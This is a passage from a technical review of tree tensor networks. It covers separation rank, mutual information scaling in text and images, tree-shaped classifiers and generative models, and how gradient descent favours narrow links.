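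Deeper models had no advantage at small sizes but overtook shallower ones at larger sizes, as predicted. The width at the crossover grew exponentially with depth, and the fit was close (R² = 0.998). Some small, deep models did worse than shallower ones, which the theory had not predicted. Extrapolating the fit, Levine and colleagues concluded that GPT-3, a 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters, should have had about 80 layers instead of 96.

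However, the fitted width grows much more slowly with depth than the theoretical threshold implies. If the crossover came at L = log3 d, the width would triple with every added layer, but in the fit it grows by about 6%. At 36 layers, the fitted width is about 1,140, while the threshold gives 3^36, or about 150 quadrillion. The experiments therefore support an exponential relation between width and depth, but not the threshold's numerical value. They are also indirect evidence about correlation structure, because they measured how well the models predicted text, not their separation ranks.

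*Which transformer architecture fits my data?* (2021) added another limit on the rank. A transformer uses an embedding matrix to convert each token into a list of numbers. The rank of this matrix cannot exceed the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and if it is smaller than the width, it replaces the width in the upper bound. With a vocabulary of 256 bytes and a width of 768, for example, much of the width is wasted, and extra depth becomes more useful than extra width even above the earlier threshold. The ranks a transformer can reach therefore depend on how its text is encoded as well as on its layers.

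### How well a tree has to approximate

These results concern exact ranks, and someone defending the claim can reply that exact loops hardly matter if a tree gives nearly the same outputs. The function (p + q)^4 shows when this reply works. Its exact rank is 5. But if p and q always lie between 0.9 and 1.1, the single product

(1 + p)^4 (1 + q)^4 / 16

is within 1.2% of the right value. If p and q can each be +1 or −1, the function is 16 when they match and 0 when they differ. The best single product then misses half of the total squared weight. The network is the same in both cases, and only the range of its inputs has changed.

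Physicists have long relied on such approximations. Felser (2021), in *Tree Tensor Networks for high-dimensional quantum systems and beyond*, includes simulations of a simplified form of electrodynamics on grids of up to 16 by 16 sites, with 35 possible states per site. A general state of the largest grid could have a rank of about 10^197 between its two halves. Trees with bond dimensions of up to about 300 were precise to between 1 part in 100 and 1 part in 100,000, enough to identify the system's phases. But the simulated states were lowest-energy states, which tend to have far less entanglement than general states. Plain trees could not stay accurate for larger systems, so Felser developed an augmented tree with additional tensors.

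For a neural network, the singular values give a first definition of a good approximation. Across a single link, the smallest possible squared error with bond dimension D is the sum of the squares of all singular values after the first D. Truncating every link of a tree this way gives a total squared error of at most the sum of the errors at each link. A binary tree over 1,024 tokens has 1,021 links above the leaves, so the total error is guaranteed to be at most 1% of the squared weight if each link loses no more than about 0.001% on average.

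That calculation weights every possible input equally, and almost all sequences of 1,024 tokens are gibberish. A tree could fit the full table well and fail on real text, or the reverse. A useful test would measure the error on text like the model's actual inputs. Squared error is also a poor measure for probabilities. Changing a token's probability from one in a thousand to one in a million hardly affects the squared error, but it adds about 10 bits to the loss whenever that token occurs. A better measure for a language model is how much worse its predictions become when the tree replaces it.

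The bond dimension also has to stay manageable as the text gets longer. The chosen tree should do better than one of the same size with the positions shuffled. If the shuffled tree does equally well, the function is easy to compress, but the chosen tree has no particular advantage.

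## Whether text and images have tree-shaped correlations, 2016 to 2025

A transformer can compute functions with very high separation ranks, but depending on the data, training could still produce a function that a narrow tree approximates well. A link with bond dimension D carries at most log2 D bits of mutual information. If the two halves of a text share 100 bits and D is 1,024, a language model limited to that link can use at most 10 of those bits, so its total loss on the second half is at least 90 bits above the minimum. A model that predicts well therefore needs links wide enough to carry the mutual information in its data.

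Researchers have measured this dependence between pairs of symbols and between blocks of symbols. The pairwise measurements fit a tree, but the block measurements are much harder to reconcile with one.

### Dependence between two symbols

Lin and Tegmark (2016), in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*, asked which random processes produce correlations like those in text. They proved that in a Markov chain, where each symbol depends only on the previous one, the mutual information between two symbols falls exponentially with distance. The exceptions are special cases, such as chains that cycle regularly, where it can level off at a constant. The result also covers hidden Markov models, whose states are unseen, so neither kind of model can produce a power law. A chain could approximate one over a limited range by treating the last 1,000 symbols as a single state, but even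 with a four-letter alphabet it would need more than 10^602 parameters.

A context-free grammar generates text using rules that replace one symbol with several others, regardless of what surrounds it. A probabilistic version picks among the possible rules at random. In Lin and Tegmark's basic model, each round replaces every symbol with q new ones, so u rounds turn one symbol into q^u, and the record of replacements forms a tree. The mutual information between two symbols falls as a power law with their distance in the text, because the path between them through the tree grows only as the logarithm of that distance. Correlations on a tree of spins fall as a power law for the same reason.

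Lin and Tegmark then measured mutual information in real sequences: 100 megabytes of English Wikipedia, 114 megabytes of French text, 27 megabytes of articles from slate.com, about 178 million base pairs of human DNA and 5,727 notes from a Bach partita. In all of them, it fell roughly as a power law. But poems seemed to account for most of the long-range dependence in the French text, and web-style markup for most of it in the Wikipedia text.

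Lin and Tegmark also trained a recurrent network with three layers of 256 units on Wikipedia and measured the text it generated. Mutual information again fell roughly as a power law, with a similar slope, although the generated text had too little at long distances. A Markov model that predicted two characters from the previous two had about 1,000 times as many parameters, but captured less than a fifth as much mutual information at separations of about five characters or more. They suggest that a recurrent network can imitate a hierarchy if its layers forget at very different speeds. But the network's connections do not form a tree over the text, so roughly power-law decay in a model's output does not show that the model is a tree.

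Pestun and Vlassopoulos proposed building long-range correlations into a language model. Their *Tensor network language model* places a tensor at each vertex of a directed graph, and they analysed trees in particular. In *Language Modeling Using Tensor Trains*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2024) describe this design as a concept that has not yet been proven in practice.

### Information shared by blocks of text

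Research on blocks of text goes back to 1990, when Hilberg conjectured that the block entropy H(L), the average number of bits needed to specify L consecutive symbols, grows as a power of L. According to *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025), he roughly estimated the exponent as 0.5 from meagre evidence on stretches of at most 100 symbols. Later estimates based on text compression support a power law more widely.

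A weaker version of the conjecture lets each new symbol also add a fixed number of bits, h. The entropy is then H(L) = hL + A·L^β, and the mutual information between two halves of a text of length L is

2H(L/2) − H(L) = A(2^(1−β) − 1)L^β

The terms containing h cancel, so the information shared by the halves grows as L^β even if most of the entropy grows in proportion to L.

Lu, Kanász-Nagy and colleagues (2021), in *Tensor networks and efficient descriptions of classical data*, measured this mutual information in WikiText-2, a collection of 600 Wikipedia articles with about 2 million tokens. They represented each word by 50 numbers from GloVe, a set of word vectors that places words with similar uses close together. They made one estimate from the distances between each sample and its nearest neighbours, and another by training a neural network to score genuine pairs of passages higher than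 mismatched pairs. The two estimates were almost identical. Over short lengths, mutual information grew as about L^0.82, which is close to a volume law, in which it grows in proportion to L. The measurements also nearly matched a model in which every word is equally correlated with every other, however far apart they are.

Chen, Comas and colleagues (2025), in *L²M*, considered that estimate biased and instead used LLaMA 3.1 405B, an open large language model with 405 billion parameters. They measured how well it predicted the second part of a text with and without the first part. The improvement from including the first part estimates the mutual information between the two. They applied this method to Wikipedia and to PG19, a collection of books published before 1919.

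When texts were divided into unequal parts, this method gave exponents from 0.67 to 0.83. A second estimator gave exponents from about 0.6 to 0.78. Dividing the texts into equal halves also gave a power law. Chen and colleagues think the true exponents are probably higher, because a language model uses long contexts imperfectly and so misses more of the shared information in longer texts. Estimates from two other models, DeepSeek V3 Base and the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.1, showed less shared information at long lengths but still looked more like a power law than logarithmic growth.

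The exact law remains unsettled. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) reports that higher-order entropies, which give more weight to frequent patterns, are compatible with growth as a power of log L at the lengths researchers can test. Such growth is eventually slower than any power of L, but it can be hard to distinguish from a power law over a limited range, so extrapolating the fitted exponents to very long texts is risky.

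### The limit for a tree in word order

In a balanced binary tree whose leaves follow word order, any stretch of text is made up of complete branches. For example, leaves 2 to 7 of an eight-leaf tree consist of leaf 2, the pair 3–4, the pair 5–6 and leaf 7, so cutting four links isolates them. Branch sizes double at each level, and a stretch needs at most two branches of each size, one towards each end, so cutting at most about 2 log2 L links isolates a stretch of length L.

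If every link has bond dimension D, the rank across this cut is at most D^(2 log2 L), and the stretch can share at most

2 log2 L · log2 D

bits with the rest of the text. With a fixed D, shared information can grow only as the logarithm of the length. MERA has the same limitation in one dimension, so adding disentanglers would not remove it.

One of the curves Chen and colleagues fitted, 4.37·L^0.69, shows the size of the gap. It gives mutual information in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

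| Length of text, L | Most links to cut, 2 log2 L | Shared information on the curve | Needed per link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 13 | about 150 bits | 11 bits |
| 1,000 tokens | 20 | about 740 bits | 37 bits |
| 10,000 tokens | 27 | about 3,600 bits | 137 bits |

A link that carries 11 bits needs a bond dimension of about 2,000, which is practical. A link that carries 37 bits needs about 137 billion, and one that carries 137 bits needs about 10^41. Many splits are even less favourable to the tree, because a single link joins the two halves at the top. A tree with narrow links would also predict noticeably worse, since 740 bits over 1,000 tokens is about three-quarters of a bit per token.

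Pairwise measurements don't reveal this problem because they don't show how much of the information shared by different pairs is the same. Chen and colleagues give the example of a text in which every token is the same, chosen at random from M possibilities. Any two tokens share log2 M bits at any distance, but the two halves of the text share no more than that in total. In Lin and Tegmark's balanced trees, too, many pairs of symbols are correlated through the same few ancestors. In real text, much more of the dependence between distant words seems to differ from pair to pair, so it adds up.

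Chen and colleagues also constructed two families of artificial data with the same power-law decay between the most distant variables. The information shared by the two halves grows as a power of L in one family and as log L in the other, so a power law between pairs is compatible with a narrow tree but is not good evidence for one. The block measurements are evidence against a fixed-capacity balanced tree that follows word order, if shared information keeps growing faster than log L.

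### Wider links near the root

One defence of the tree is to let its links widen towards the root, and the artificial data with power-law growth show how this could work. Each layer combines three independent copies of the previous layer with fresh random noise, producing a sequence four times as long. The information shared by the sequence's two halves roughly triples whenever its length L quadruples, so it grows as about L^0.79. In the family with logarithmic growth, each layer uses only one copy of the previous layer, and noise fills the other three places. Both constructions also add correlations between neighbours. Chen and colleagues note that without these correlations, the power-law construction would simply be a tree.

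In a tree tensor network, the number of channels a link needs grows exponentially with the number of bits it carries, so sending 740 bits through a single link would take 2^740 channels. A nonlinear network can instead treat n numbers as n separate pieces of information, so 47 numbers stored with 16 bits each could in principle hold 740 bits. A tree-shaped nonlinear network could therefore match the measurements with summaries of moderate size, even though the corresponding tensor network would be impossibly large.

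The summaries would still have to grow with the text. Chen and colleagues proved that the information a model can carry from the past to the future is at most proportional to the size of its memory, plus a constant. The memory must therefore grow at least as fast as L^β. A transformer meets this requirement because it stores numbers for every earlier token. Fixed-size recurrent networks do not, and neither do related designs such as Mamba, which compresses the past into a state of constant size.

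To test this, they trained GPT-2 and Mamba models on 4,096-token passages from PG19. A GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters and a Mamba model with 130 million performed about equally well near the start of a passage, but GPT-2 did clearly better later on. A GPT-2 model with 355 million parameters did worse near the start than a Mamba model more than twice its size, but caught up by the end of the passage. These results fit the theorem, although the two designs differ in more than the size of their memory.

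Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Tree?*, tested tree-shaped models more directly. On simple children's stories, their models came close to the best achievable prediction with contexts of up to about eight tokens, but did worse than deep transformers on longer contexts. The gap shrank steadily with wider models, as expected if narrow links were the problem. Das and colleagues caution that poor training methods could also explain the gap.

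### Trees that follow syntax

The logarithmic limit also depends on the shape of the tree, because a context-free grammar with unbalanced trees can produce a volume law. For example, a grammar can start in the middle of a text and repeatedly add the same random bit to both ends. This produces a palindrome, such as 01100110, whose two halves share L/2 bits. As with the symmetric row of pixels, a tree that pairs mirror-image positions still needs only narrow links.

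Natural sentences contain similar nesting, as in "the rat that the cat chased escaped", but people rarely nest clauses more than two or three levels deep. Lu and colleagues proposed a different explanation, a toy model based on a dependency tree, which links words directly to other words without the hidden nodes of Lin and Tegmark's model. In the toy model, both the pairwise correlations and the block information follow power laws.

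A rough calculation shows how links between words could have this effect. Suppose every word depends on one earlier word, which is r places back with a probability proportional to r^(−1.2). The links always form a tree, because each word has a single parent. A link of length r can cross a given boundary from r different starting points, so the number of crossing links with lengths up to L is proportional to

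Σ r · r^(−1.2) = Σ r^(−0.2)

which grows as about L^0.8. If most links carry separate information, the information shared across the boundary grows at the same rate. A tensor network that followed these links could still have a fixed bond dimension, no larger than the vocabulary.

However, the dependencies between words differ from text to text. A tree tensor network uses the same tree for every input, but the seventh word may depend on the third in one sentence and on the sixth in another. Averaging over all sentences mixes many trees, and the rank of the mixture can be as large as the sum of their ranks. To follow syntax, a network would therefore have to choose a tree for each input. Claiming that it does this is different from claiming that its function fits one narrow tree.

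In *Rethinking the Relationship between the Power Law and Hierarchical Structures*, Nakaishi, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) tested whether real syntax has the properties on which Lin and Tegmark's argument depends. Their main data were parse trees for about a million sentences from the Wall Street Journal, and they repeated the analysis on English Wikipedia and a collection of Japanese sentences. For each dataset, they first reduced the grammatical labels to a small set (eleven for the main data).

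Lin and Tegmark's argument requires mutual information to fall exponentially with distance through the tree, but in the parse trees a power law fitted much better. The argument also requires balanced trees, in which distance along the sentence grows exponentially with distance through the tree. In the Wall Street Journal sentences, distance along the sentence grew only as the 0.72 power of distance through the tree, which is slower than linear growth. English sentences tend to branch to the right and Japanese ones to the left, so their parse trees are closer to chains than to balanced trees. A chain-like tree has few links across any boundary, so it is unlikely to produce the large amounts of information that blocks of text share.

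Nakaishi and colleagues also tested context-free independence, the assumption that a node's label contains everything relevant about what lies outside its branch. They took pairs of nodes with fixed labels, such as two noun phrases, and measured the mutual information between the children of one and the children of the other. Under the assumption it should be zero, but it was clearly positive and declined only as a power law with distance. This rules out a simple grammar with those labels, but not a tree whose links carry more information. Two noun phrases in one sentence may be related by their topic or by whether they are singular, and the label "noun phrase" includes neither.

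These tests cover single sentences. Paragraphs and chapters may form a more balanced hierarchy above the sentence level, but Nakaishi and colleagues say the available collections of annotated discourse are too small to test this.

### Images

Convy, Huggins and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual Information Scaling for Tensor Network Machine Learning*, tested whether the information shared between a central square of pixels and the rest of an image follows an area law or something closer to a volume law. They estimated this information using logistic regression, after checking the method on artificial Gaussian data with known patterns of dependence. They found clear evidence of an area law in Tiny Images, a large collection of small photographs, but not in MNIST's handwritten digits.

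Lu and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Besides their two estimators for text, they used a network that predicts each pixel from earlier ones. MNIST came close to an area law, while Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) exceeded it. CIFAR-10's photographs come from Tiny Images, so the disagreement is probably due more to the methods than to the pictures. Information between large groups of pixels is hard to estimate from a finite sample, and neither result settles how it grows in natural images.

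A tree tensor network with a small bond dimension cannot represent even area-law correlations across a large grid. Under an area law, the correlations between a square region and its surroundings grow in proportion to the square's side. But cutting four links can isolate a large central square as well as a small one, so the bond dimension has to grow exponentially with the side, as in Vidal's two-dimensional systems.

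Convy and colleagues also proved that, for a tensor network that outputs class probabilities, the mutual information in the data puts a lower bound on the entanglement the network needs, if the inputs are suitably encoded. They recommend networks shaped like a two-dimensional grid, because the number of links leaving a region grows with the length of its boundary. Such grids contain loops, and Lu and colleagues point out that contracting them exactly is intractable in the worst case.

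### When data suit a tree

Alexander, De La Vega and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Data Suitable for a Locally Connected Neural Network?*, turned these ideas into a condition for classification. They studied a binary tree tensor network in which every internal link has the same width, R. As the measure of dependence they used entanglement entropy. For a given split of the inputs, let σ1, σ2 and so on be the singular values of a tensor arranged as a matrix. The entropy is

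−Σ p_i ln p_i, where p_i = σ_i² / Σ_j σ_j²

Only the splits that match the tree matter. Alexander and colleagues call these canonical partitions. With eight inputs, each canonical partition separates one half, a neighbouring pair or a single input from the rest.

They first proved that if the network approximates a tensor well, the tensor's entropy across every canonical partition cannot be much larger than ln R. For a width R of 4,096, ln R is about 8.3, whereas a random tensor with 1,024 inputs has an entropy in the hundreds across its two halves. They also proved the converse, that the network can fit the tensor if all these entropies are low enough. They then showed that the network's achievable classification accuracy depends on how well it can fit one tensor, an average of the labelled examples. Accurate prediction is therefore possible if and only if this tensor has low entanglement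 entropy across the canonical partitions.

Because the tensor includes the labels, the condition depends on the task as well as the inputs. Cohen and Shashua found that the same pictures of blobs suited one tree when the task was to judge solidity and a different tree when it was to judge symmetry. Alexander and colleagues tested their condition on ordinary convolutional and recurrent networks and on networks with local attention, none of which the theorems cover. Across several datasets, accuracy was higher where the entanglement was lower.

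The condition also suggests that rearranging the inputs could improve accuracy. Finding the arrangement with the least entanglement would take too much computation, so Alexander and colleagues used correlations between inputs instead. Their algorithm divides the inputs into two equal groups with as little correlation between them as possible, then divides each group in the same way. Rearranging the inputs this way substantially improved the accuracy of all three kinds of network, and worked better than IGTD, an earlier rearrangement method for convolutional networks.

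The method rearranges the inputs of every example in the same way, which makes sense when each input has a fixed meaning, such as a column in a table of measurements. No fixed rearrangement can group the words of a text by syntax, because syntax changes from sentence to sentence.

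## Networks built as trees and how well they perform, 2017 to 2025

Alexander and colleagues rearranged data to suit existing networks. Other researchers have built networks as trees and trained them on standard tasks. If such a network does well, a tree with links as wide as its own is enough for the task. But an ordinary network with the same score may not compute a tree-like function, because separation rank depends on a network's output for every possible input. Two classifiers can agree on all the photographs in a test set and give unrelated answers on the far more numerous images that look like noise.

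### Training a tree

The output of a tree tensor network is linear in the entries of any one of its tensors, so improving one tensor while the others stay fixed is much easier than improving them all together. Sweeping algorithms, which physicists developed for quantum states, use this by moving through the tree and updating one tensor, or two neighbours, at a time.

*Tree Tensor Networks for Generative Modeling* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes both versions. The two-tensor update merges two neighbouring tensors by contracting the link between them, adjusts the merged tensor to reduce the error, and splits it again with a singular value decomposition. Only the largest singular values are kept, and their number becomes the link's new bond dimension, which can therefore grow or shrink during training. The algorithm keeps all the other tensors as isometries, so that discarding the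 smallest singular values at this link changes the whole table as little as possible.

The alternative is to adjust every tensor at once by gradient descent, as in ordinary neural networks.

### Early image classifiers

In *Machine Learning by Unitary Tensor Network of Hierarchical Tree Structure*, Liu, Ran and colleagues (2017) trained trees on MNIST's handwritten digits, reduced to 16 by 16 pixels. Each tensor joined four neighbouring positions into one, so four layers covered the image. They trained a separate tree for each digit and required every tensor to be an isometry, which reduces training to maximizing the output's overlap with the correct label. To update a tensor, they contracted everything else in the network, including the training images, into a matrix E. If E = USVᵀ is its singular value decomposition, the best new tensor is VUᵀ.

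With bond dimensions of 8 to 10, the ten trees together classified 98% of the training images and 95% of the test images correctly. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 training images per class, test accuracy fell once the bond dimension exceeded 4, although training accuracy kept rising. More training images reduced this overfitting, so the best bond dimension depends partly on the amount of data. For CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues reported only how well a tree classified greyscale photographs as horses or planes.

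They also measured the entanglement entropy between halves of the image, found it to be small, and concluded that trees represent these classifiers efficiently. However, the trees they measured had a bond dimension of 3, and each half of the image was connected to the top tensor by two links. The entropy therefore could not have exceeded ln 9, or about 2.2, whatever the task required.

Stoudenmire (2018), in *Learning Relevant Features of Data with Multi-scale Tensor Networks*, built most of the tree without using the labels. A pixel with brightness x becomes the pair (1, x), so two neighbouring pixels give the four products 1, x1, x2 and x1x2. The algorithm calculates how these products vary together across the training images and keeps the combinations with the largest weights, by the same rule White used for quantum chains. These combinations become the inputs to the next layer. Only the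 top tensor, which joins the outputs of the last two branches, is trained on the labels.

| Share of the weight discarded at each step | Widths of the two top links | Test accuracy on MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.1% | 107 and 151 | 97.44% |
| up to 0.06% | 328 and 444 | 98.08% |
| up to 0.04%, with guidance from labels | 279 and 393 | 98.11% |

In the first of these networks, the links between the lower layers had dimensions of only about 3 to 15, but the dimensions rose sharply near the top. A summary chosen without labels keeps whatever varies most between images, even if it does not help to identify the digit. For the last row, Stoudenmire used a simple linear classifier to influence which combinations the lower layers kept, which allowed the top links to be narrower with no loss of accuracy.

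Stoudenmire classified Fashion-MNIST's pictures of clothing using four tree layers with a chain of bond dimension 300 on top. A chain has no loops, so the whole network was still a tree. Its accuracy was 88.97%, close to the 89.9% of AlexNet, an early deep convolutional network, but below the 93.7% of GoogLeNet, a later one.

### A generative tree compared with a chain

Cheng and colleagues trained trees on the harder task of learning the probability of every possible image. Their model makes each probability proportional to the square of the network's output, so it is never negative even if the tensors contain negative numbers. Physicists call such a model a Born machine, after the Born rule, which turns quantum states into probabilities.

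They trained it on 50,000 black-and-white MNIST digits and compared it with a chain. The maximum bond dimension was 50 for the tree and 100 for the chain, and at those sizes both contain roughly 16 or 17 million numbers. The scores below are the average negative log-probability of a test image, in nats, and lower is better.

| Model | Score on test images |
|---|---|
| Tree of two-valued hidden variables | 175.8 |
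| Chain of tensors | 101.5 |
| Tree tensor network, pixels in row order | 96.9 |
| Tree tensor network, pixels grouped in two dimensions | 94.3 |
| Restricted Boltzmann machine | about 86.3 |
| Variational autoencoder | about 84.8 |
| PixelCNN | 81.3 |

The last two models are neural networks that generate images. Trees did better than the chain, and grouping pixels by their position in the image helped further. The tree reproduced correlations between both nearby and distant pixels, while the chain reproduced only those between nearby ones. The best tree was still 13 nats (about 19 bits) per image behind PixelCNN. Cheng and colleagues suggest adding disentanglers or using a two-dimensional grid of tensors, either of which would introduce loops. The review *Quantum-inspired tensor networks in machine learning models* (2026) likewise describes trees as less able than looped networks to capture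 long-range correlations.

In another experiment, the models had to memorise ten random patterns. A tree with bond dimension 10 succeeded however long the patterns were, while a chain with bond dimension 12 failed on long ones. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the way correlations decay along a chain. But a table that is nonzero only for ten patterns is a sum of ten products, so its rank is at most 10 across every split, and a chain with bond dimension 10 can represent it exactly. The chain must have failed because training did not find that representation.

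### MERA in place of dense layers

Hallam and colleagues kept an image classifier's convolutional layers but replaced two dense layers, in which every output depends on every input, with MERA layers, which are tensor networks. They trained each network ten times on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred.

| Type of layer | Weights (CIFAR-10) | Accuracy (CIFAR-10) | Accuracy (CIFAR-100) |
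|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 17,040,000 | 88.9% | 61.8% |
| Dense, much smaller | 21,440 | 86.5% | 53.4% |
| MERA | 1,192 | 88.5% | 58.4% |
| Chain of tensors | 1,312 | 87.9% | 57.9% |

The compression is remarkable, but it reveals little about how the network combines parts of an image. To apply MERA, Hallam and colleagues reshaped a list of 4,096 activations into a tensor with twelve two-valued indices. Each leaf of the MERA therefore corresponds to one binary digit of a position in that list, not to a region of the image. They argued that a plain tree would do worse than MERA but did not test one, so the experiment does not show how much the disentanglers contribute.

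### The Deep Tree Tensor Network

For several years, tree networks were limited to small images. *Deep Tree Tensor Networks* (Nie, 2025) reported competitive results on ImageNet-1K, a standard set of 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The network converts small image patches into lists of features, then passes them through a stack of 34 to 56 identical blocks called antisymmetric interaction modules.

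Each block sends its input x through two branches. One branch mixes the channels at each position and then mixes neighbouring positions with a 3-by-3 convolution, and the other does this in the reverse order. The block multiplies the two results entry by entry, applies another matrix and adds the original input:

x′ = x + B((A1x) * (A2x))

Here A1 and A2 are the two branches, B is the last matrix, and * is entry-by-entry multiplication. This is a bilinear layer with a skip connection and no activation function.

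Nie also trained versions with layer normalisation, which rescales a list of activations using its own mean and standard deviation. Dividing by a standard deviation is not a multilinear operation, so Nie claims equivalence to a tree only for the network without layer normalisation. The network also uses batch normalisation, but this does not break the equivalence because after training it rescales by fixed amounts, which the neighbouring matrices can absorb.

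| Network | Weights (millions) | Operations per image (billions) | Accuracy on ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small tree network, no layer normalisation | 12.3 | 4.1 | 77.2% |
| Small tree network, with layer normalisation | 12.3 | 4.1 | 79.4% |
| Large tree network, with layer normalisation | 35.9 | 12.3 | 82.4% |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 25.0 | 4.1 | 77.2% |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 24.0 | 5.0 | 81.2% |
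| Swin-T (transformer) | 29.0 | 4.5 | 81.3% |

The tree-equivalent version matches ResNet-50, a 2015 design, with half as many weights. It is about four percentage points behind the two transformers, which have about 2 and 2.4 times as many weights. The large network beats the transformers, but it uses layer normalisation and more than twice as many operations. Nie gives no error bars, so small differences may not mean much.

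However, the tree relies on copying its input, as other stacks of bilinear layers do. The small network's 44 blocks unfold into about 18 trillion leaves. Each leaf receives the features of the whole image, so the tree's inner links do not directly limit how parts of the image interact. Nie writes that "the tree topology was not an initial design constraint".

Nie regards this reuse of the input as an advantage. In earlier tensor networks, each input typically entered only once, so a feature could not be multiplied by itself. Nie gives this limitation and slow computation as the two main reasons those networks had not progressed beyond simple tasks. The network also differs from earlier ones in its convolutions and shared weights, so the results do not show how much reusing the input contributes.

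Nie also proves that the network can be rewritten as a conventional tensor network in which each input appears once and the bond dimension is finite, but does not prove that this dimension is small. The ImageNet results therefore show that a network can classify photographs well using only addition and multiplication. It remains unknown whether a narrow tree over separate parts of the image could do the same.

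### Learning the shape of the tree

The designers of these networks chose the tree in advance. Harada, Okubo and Kawashima instead learn it from data in *Tensor tree learns hidden relational structures in data to construct generative models*. Their method merges two neighbouring tensors into one with four links, a, b, c and d. This tensor can be split again in three ways: ab from cd, ac from bd, or ad from bc. The method briefly trains all three, estimates the mutual information across each new link, and keeps the split with the least. Repeating this across the tree tends to bring strongly dependent variables together.

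On handwritten digits, the method started from a random tree, without information about where the pixels were. At bond dimensions around 10, the learned tree did about as well as a balanced tree built with knowledge of the pixels' positions, and much better than a balanced tree with the pixels shuffled. Pixels from the middle of the image ended up near the centre of the learned tree. Because the shuffled tree had the same bond dimension, the comparison is good evidence that the choice of tree matters for these images.

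The method recovered the index's sectors from share prices, and the model predicted unseen data best with a bond dimension of about 4. Utility companies formed their own branch in every run, but the arrangement of the sectors depended on the random starting tree, so not every feature of a learned tree reflects the data.

Akamatsu, Harada and colleagues (2025), in *Plastic Tensor Networks for Interpretable Generative Modeling*, tested whether such methods can recover a known tree. They generated data from a random binary tree with 16 visible leaves, in which each hidden value passed to the next level unchanged with probability 0.8. Each method found the correct tree in all ten trials. In one version, every tensor entry had to be non-negative, which makes the model a hidden Markov model on a tree. The transition probabilities recovered from its tensors clustered around 0.8 and 0.2, matching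 those used to generate the data.

A harder test used groups of three bits in which the third is 1 only when the first two differ. No two bits in a group are correlated, so a standard clustering method based on pairwise distances failed. The Born machine found all 16 groups. The non-negative version had difficulty on its own but succeeded when it started from the Born machine's tree. *Multivariate quantum state preparation with optimized tensor networks* (2026) builds a tree by repeatedly dividing the variables according to a pairwise measure of dependence. Depending on the measure, methods like this could miss relations that only appear among three or more variables.

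Learned shapes can also save much space. Guo, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Search of Tree Tensor Networks for High-Dimensional Data*, compressed physics simulations, including fluid and heat flow. Their search typically gave 2.5 to 100 times more compression than standard chains and balanced trees. When they reused a shape found for one dataset on a related one, its compression was usually within 10% of the best that a new search found.

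These searches return a tree even for random bits, so finding one does not show that the data are hierarchical.

### Whether capacity or training is the limit

When a tree does worse than an ordinary network, the tree may be unable to represent a good solution, or training may have failed to find one. Liu, Zhang and Van den Broeck (2022), in *Scaling Up Probabilistic Circuits by Latent Variable Distillation*, separated these explanations for probabilistic circuits, a closely related family of models. These circuits compute probabilities by adding and multiplying, and each multiplication joins separate groups of variables. They include hidden Markov models, which are chains, and tree tensor networks with non-negative entries.

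The researchers trained hidden Markov models with 128 to 1,250 hidden states on 32-token stretches of Wikipedia text. Larger models soon stopped improving when training started from random weights. The researchers then used BERT, a transformer that converts text into lists of numbers, to assign provisional hidden states. They clustered similar continuations of the text at each position and treated the cluster as the hidden state. After training the models on these provisional states, they removed the states and continued training with the original objective.

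Models trained this way kept improving as they grew. They had the same form and numbers of states as the models that had plateaued, so the plateau came from training, not from a lack of capacity. *Understanding the Distillation Process from Deep Generative Models to Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* (2023) attributes such plateaus to the difficulty of finding good solutions when a model has many layers of hidden variables. With similar training, probabilistic circuits for images became competitive with some variational autoencoders and other neural generators.

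Poor training could therefore explain part of the gap between Cheng and colleagues' tree and PixelCNN. But better training cannot remove the limit that bond dimension places on mutual information, and 32-token stretches are too short to test the large bond dimensions that long texts appear to need.

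## Whether trained networks learn the tree in their data, 2022 to 2026

The designer of a tree tensor network sets the maximum width of each link, but gradient descent determines how much of that width the final function needs. A network with no built-in tree might also learn one from hierarchical data. Researchers have studied both, mostly with artificial data, where they know the true tree and can compare the trained network with it.

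### Why gradient descent favours narrow links

Razin, Maman and Cohen (2022), in *Implicit Regularization in Hierarchical Tensor Factorization and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, analysed deep arithmetic circuits with no limit on the number of channels. They describe each node of the tree as a sum of components, one per channel. A component is a product of weight vectors, one for each branch below the node and one for the link above it, so in a binary tree it has three. Its size σ is the product of their lengths. During training, this size changes at the rate

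dσ/dt = 3g·σ^(4/3)

where g is how much the training error falls per unit increase in σ. Because of the factor σ^(4/3), growth speeds up as a component gets larger, as in shallow circuits.

Suppose two components have the same constant g and start at sizes 0.001 and 0.00075. By the equation, σ^(−1/3) falls at the constant rate g, from 10 for the larger component and 11 for the smaller. When the larger one reaches size 1, the smaller one has reached only 0.125. If both start a thousand times smaller, the smaller one has reached only 0.00075 at that point. Training therefore tends to add components one after another, and it stops once a few large ones fit the data. The number of large components at a node limits the effective rank across the links below it, so the final function has low rank across the tree's own splits.

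The equation is exact only if training takes infinitely small steps and the vectors in each component start with equal lengths, which is an idealisation of starting close to zero. Razin and colleagues proved that a circuit with few large components is close to one with narrow links. They did not prove that training always finds the lowest ranks, because their argument holds only if g stays at least as high for the large components as for the small ones. "Lowest" can also be ambiguous, because some problems they constructed have several solutions, each with a lower rank than the others across one link and a higher rank across another.

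They also ran the reconstruction experiment from shallow circuits on a tensor with rank 5 across every split in the tree. The components again grew one after another, and the reconstruction was accurate.

For a convolutional network, low rank between distant regions of an image means weak long-range dependence. Razin and colleagues therefore suspected that such networks fail at long-range tasks partly because of their training, not only their design. They tested whether ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 could tell if two CIFAR-10 photographs placed in one image showed the same kind of object. As the gap between the photographs grew, ResNet-18's accuracy fell to nearly 50%, which is chance level.

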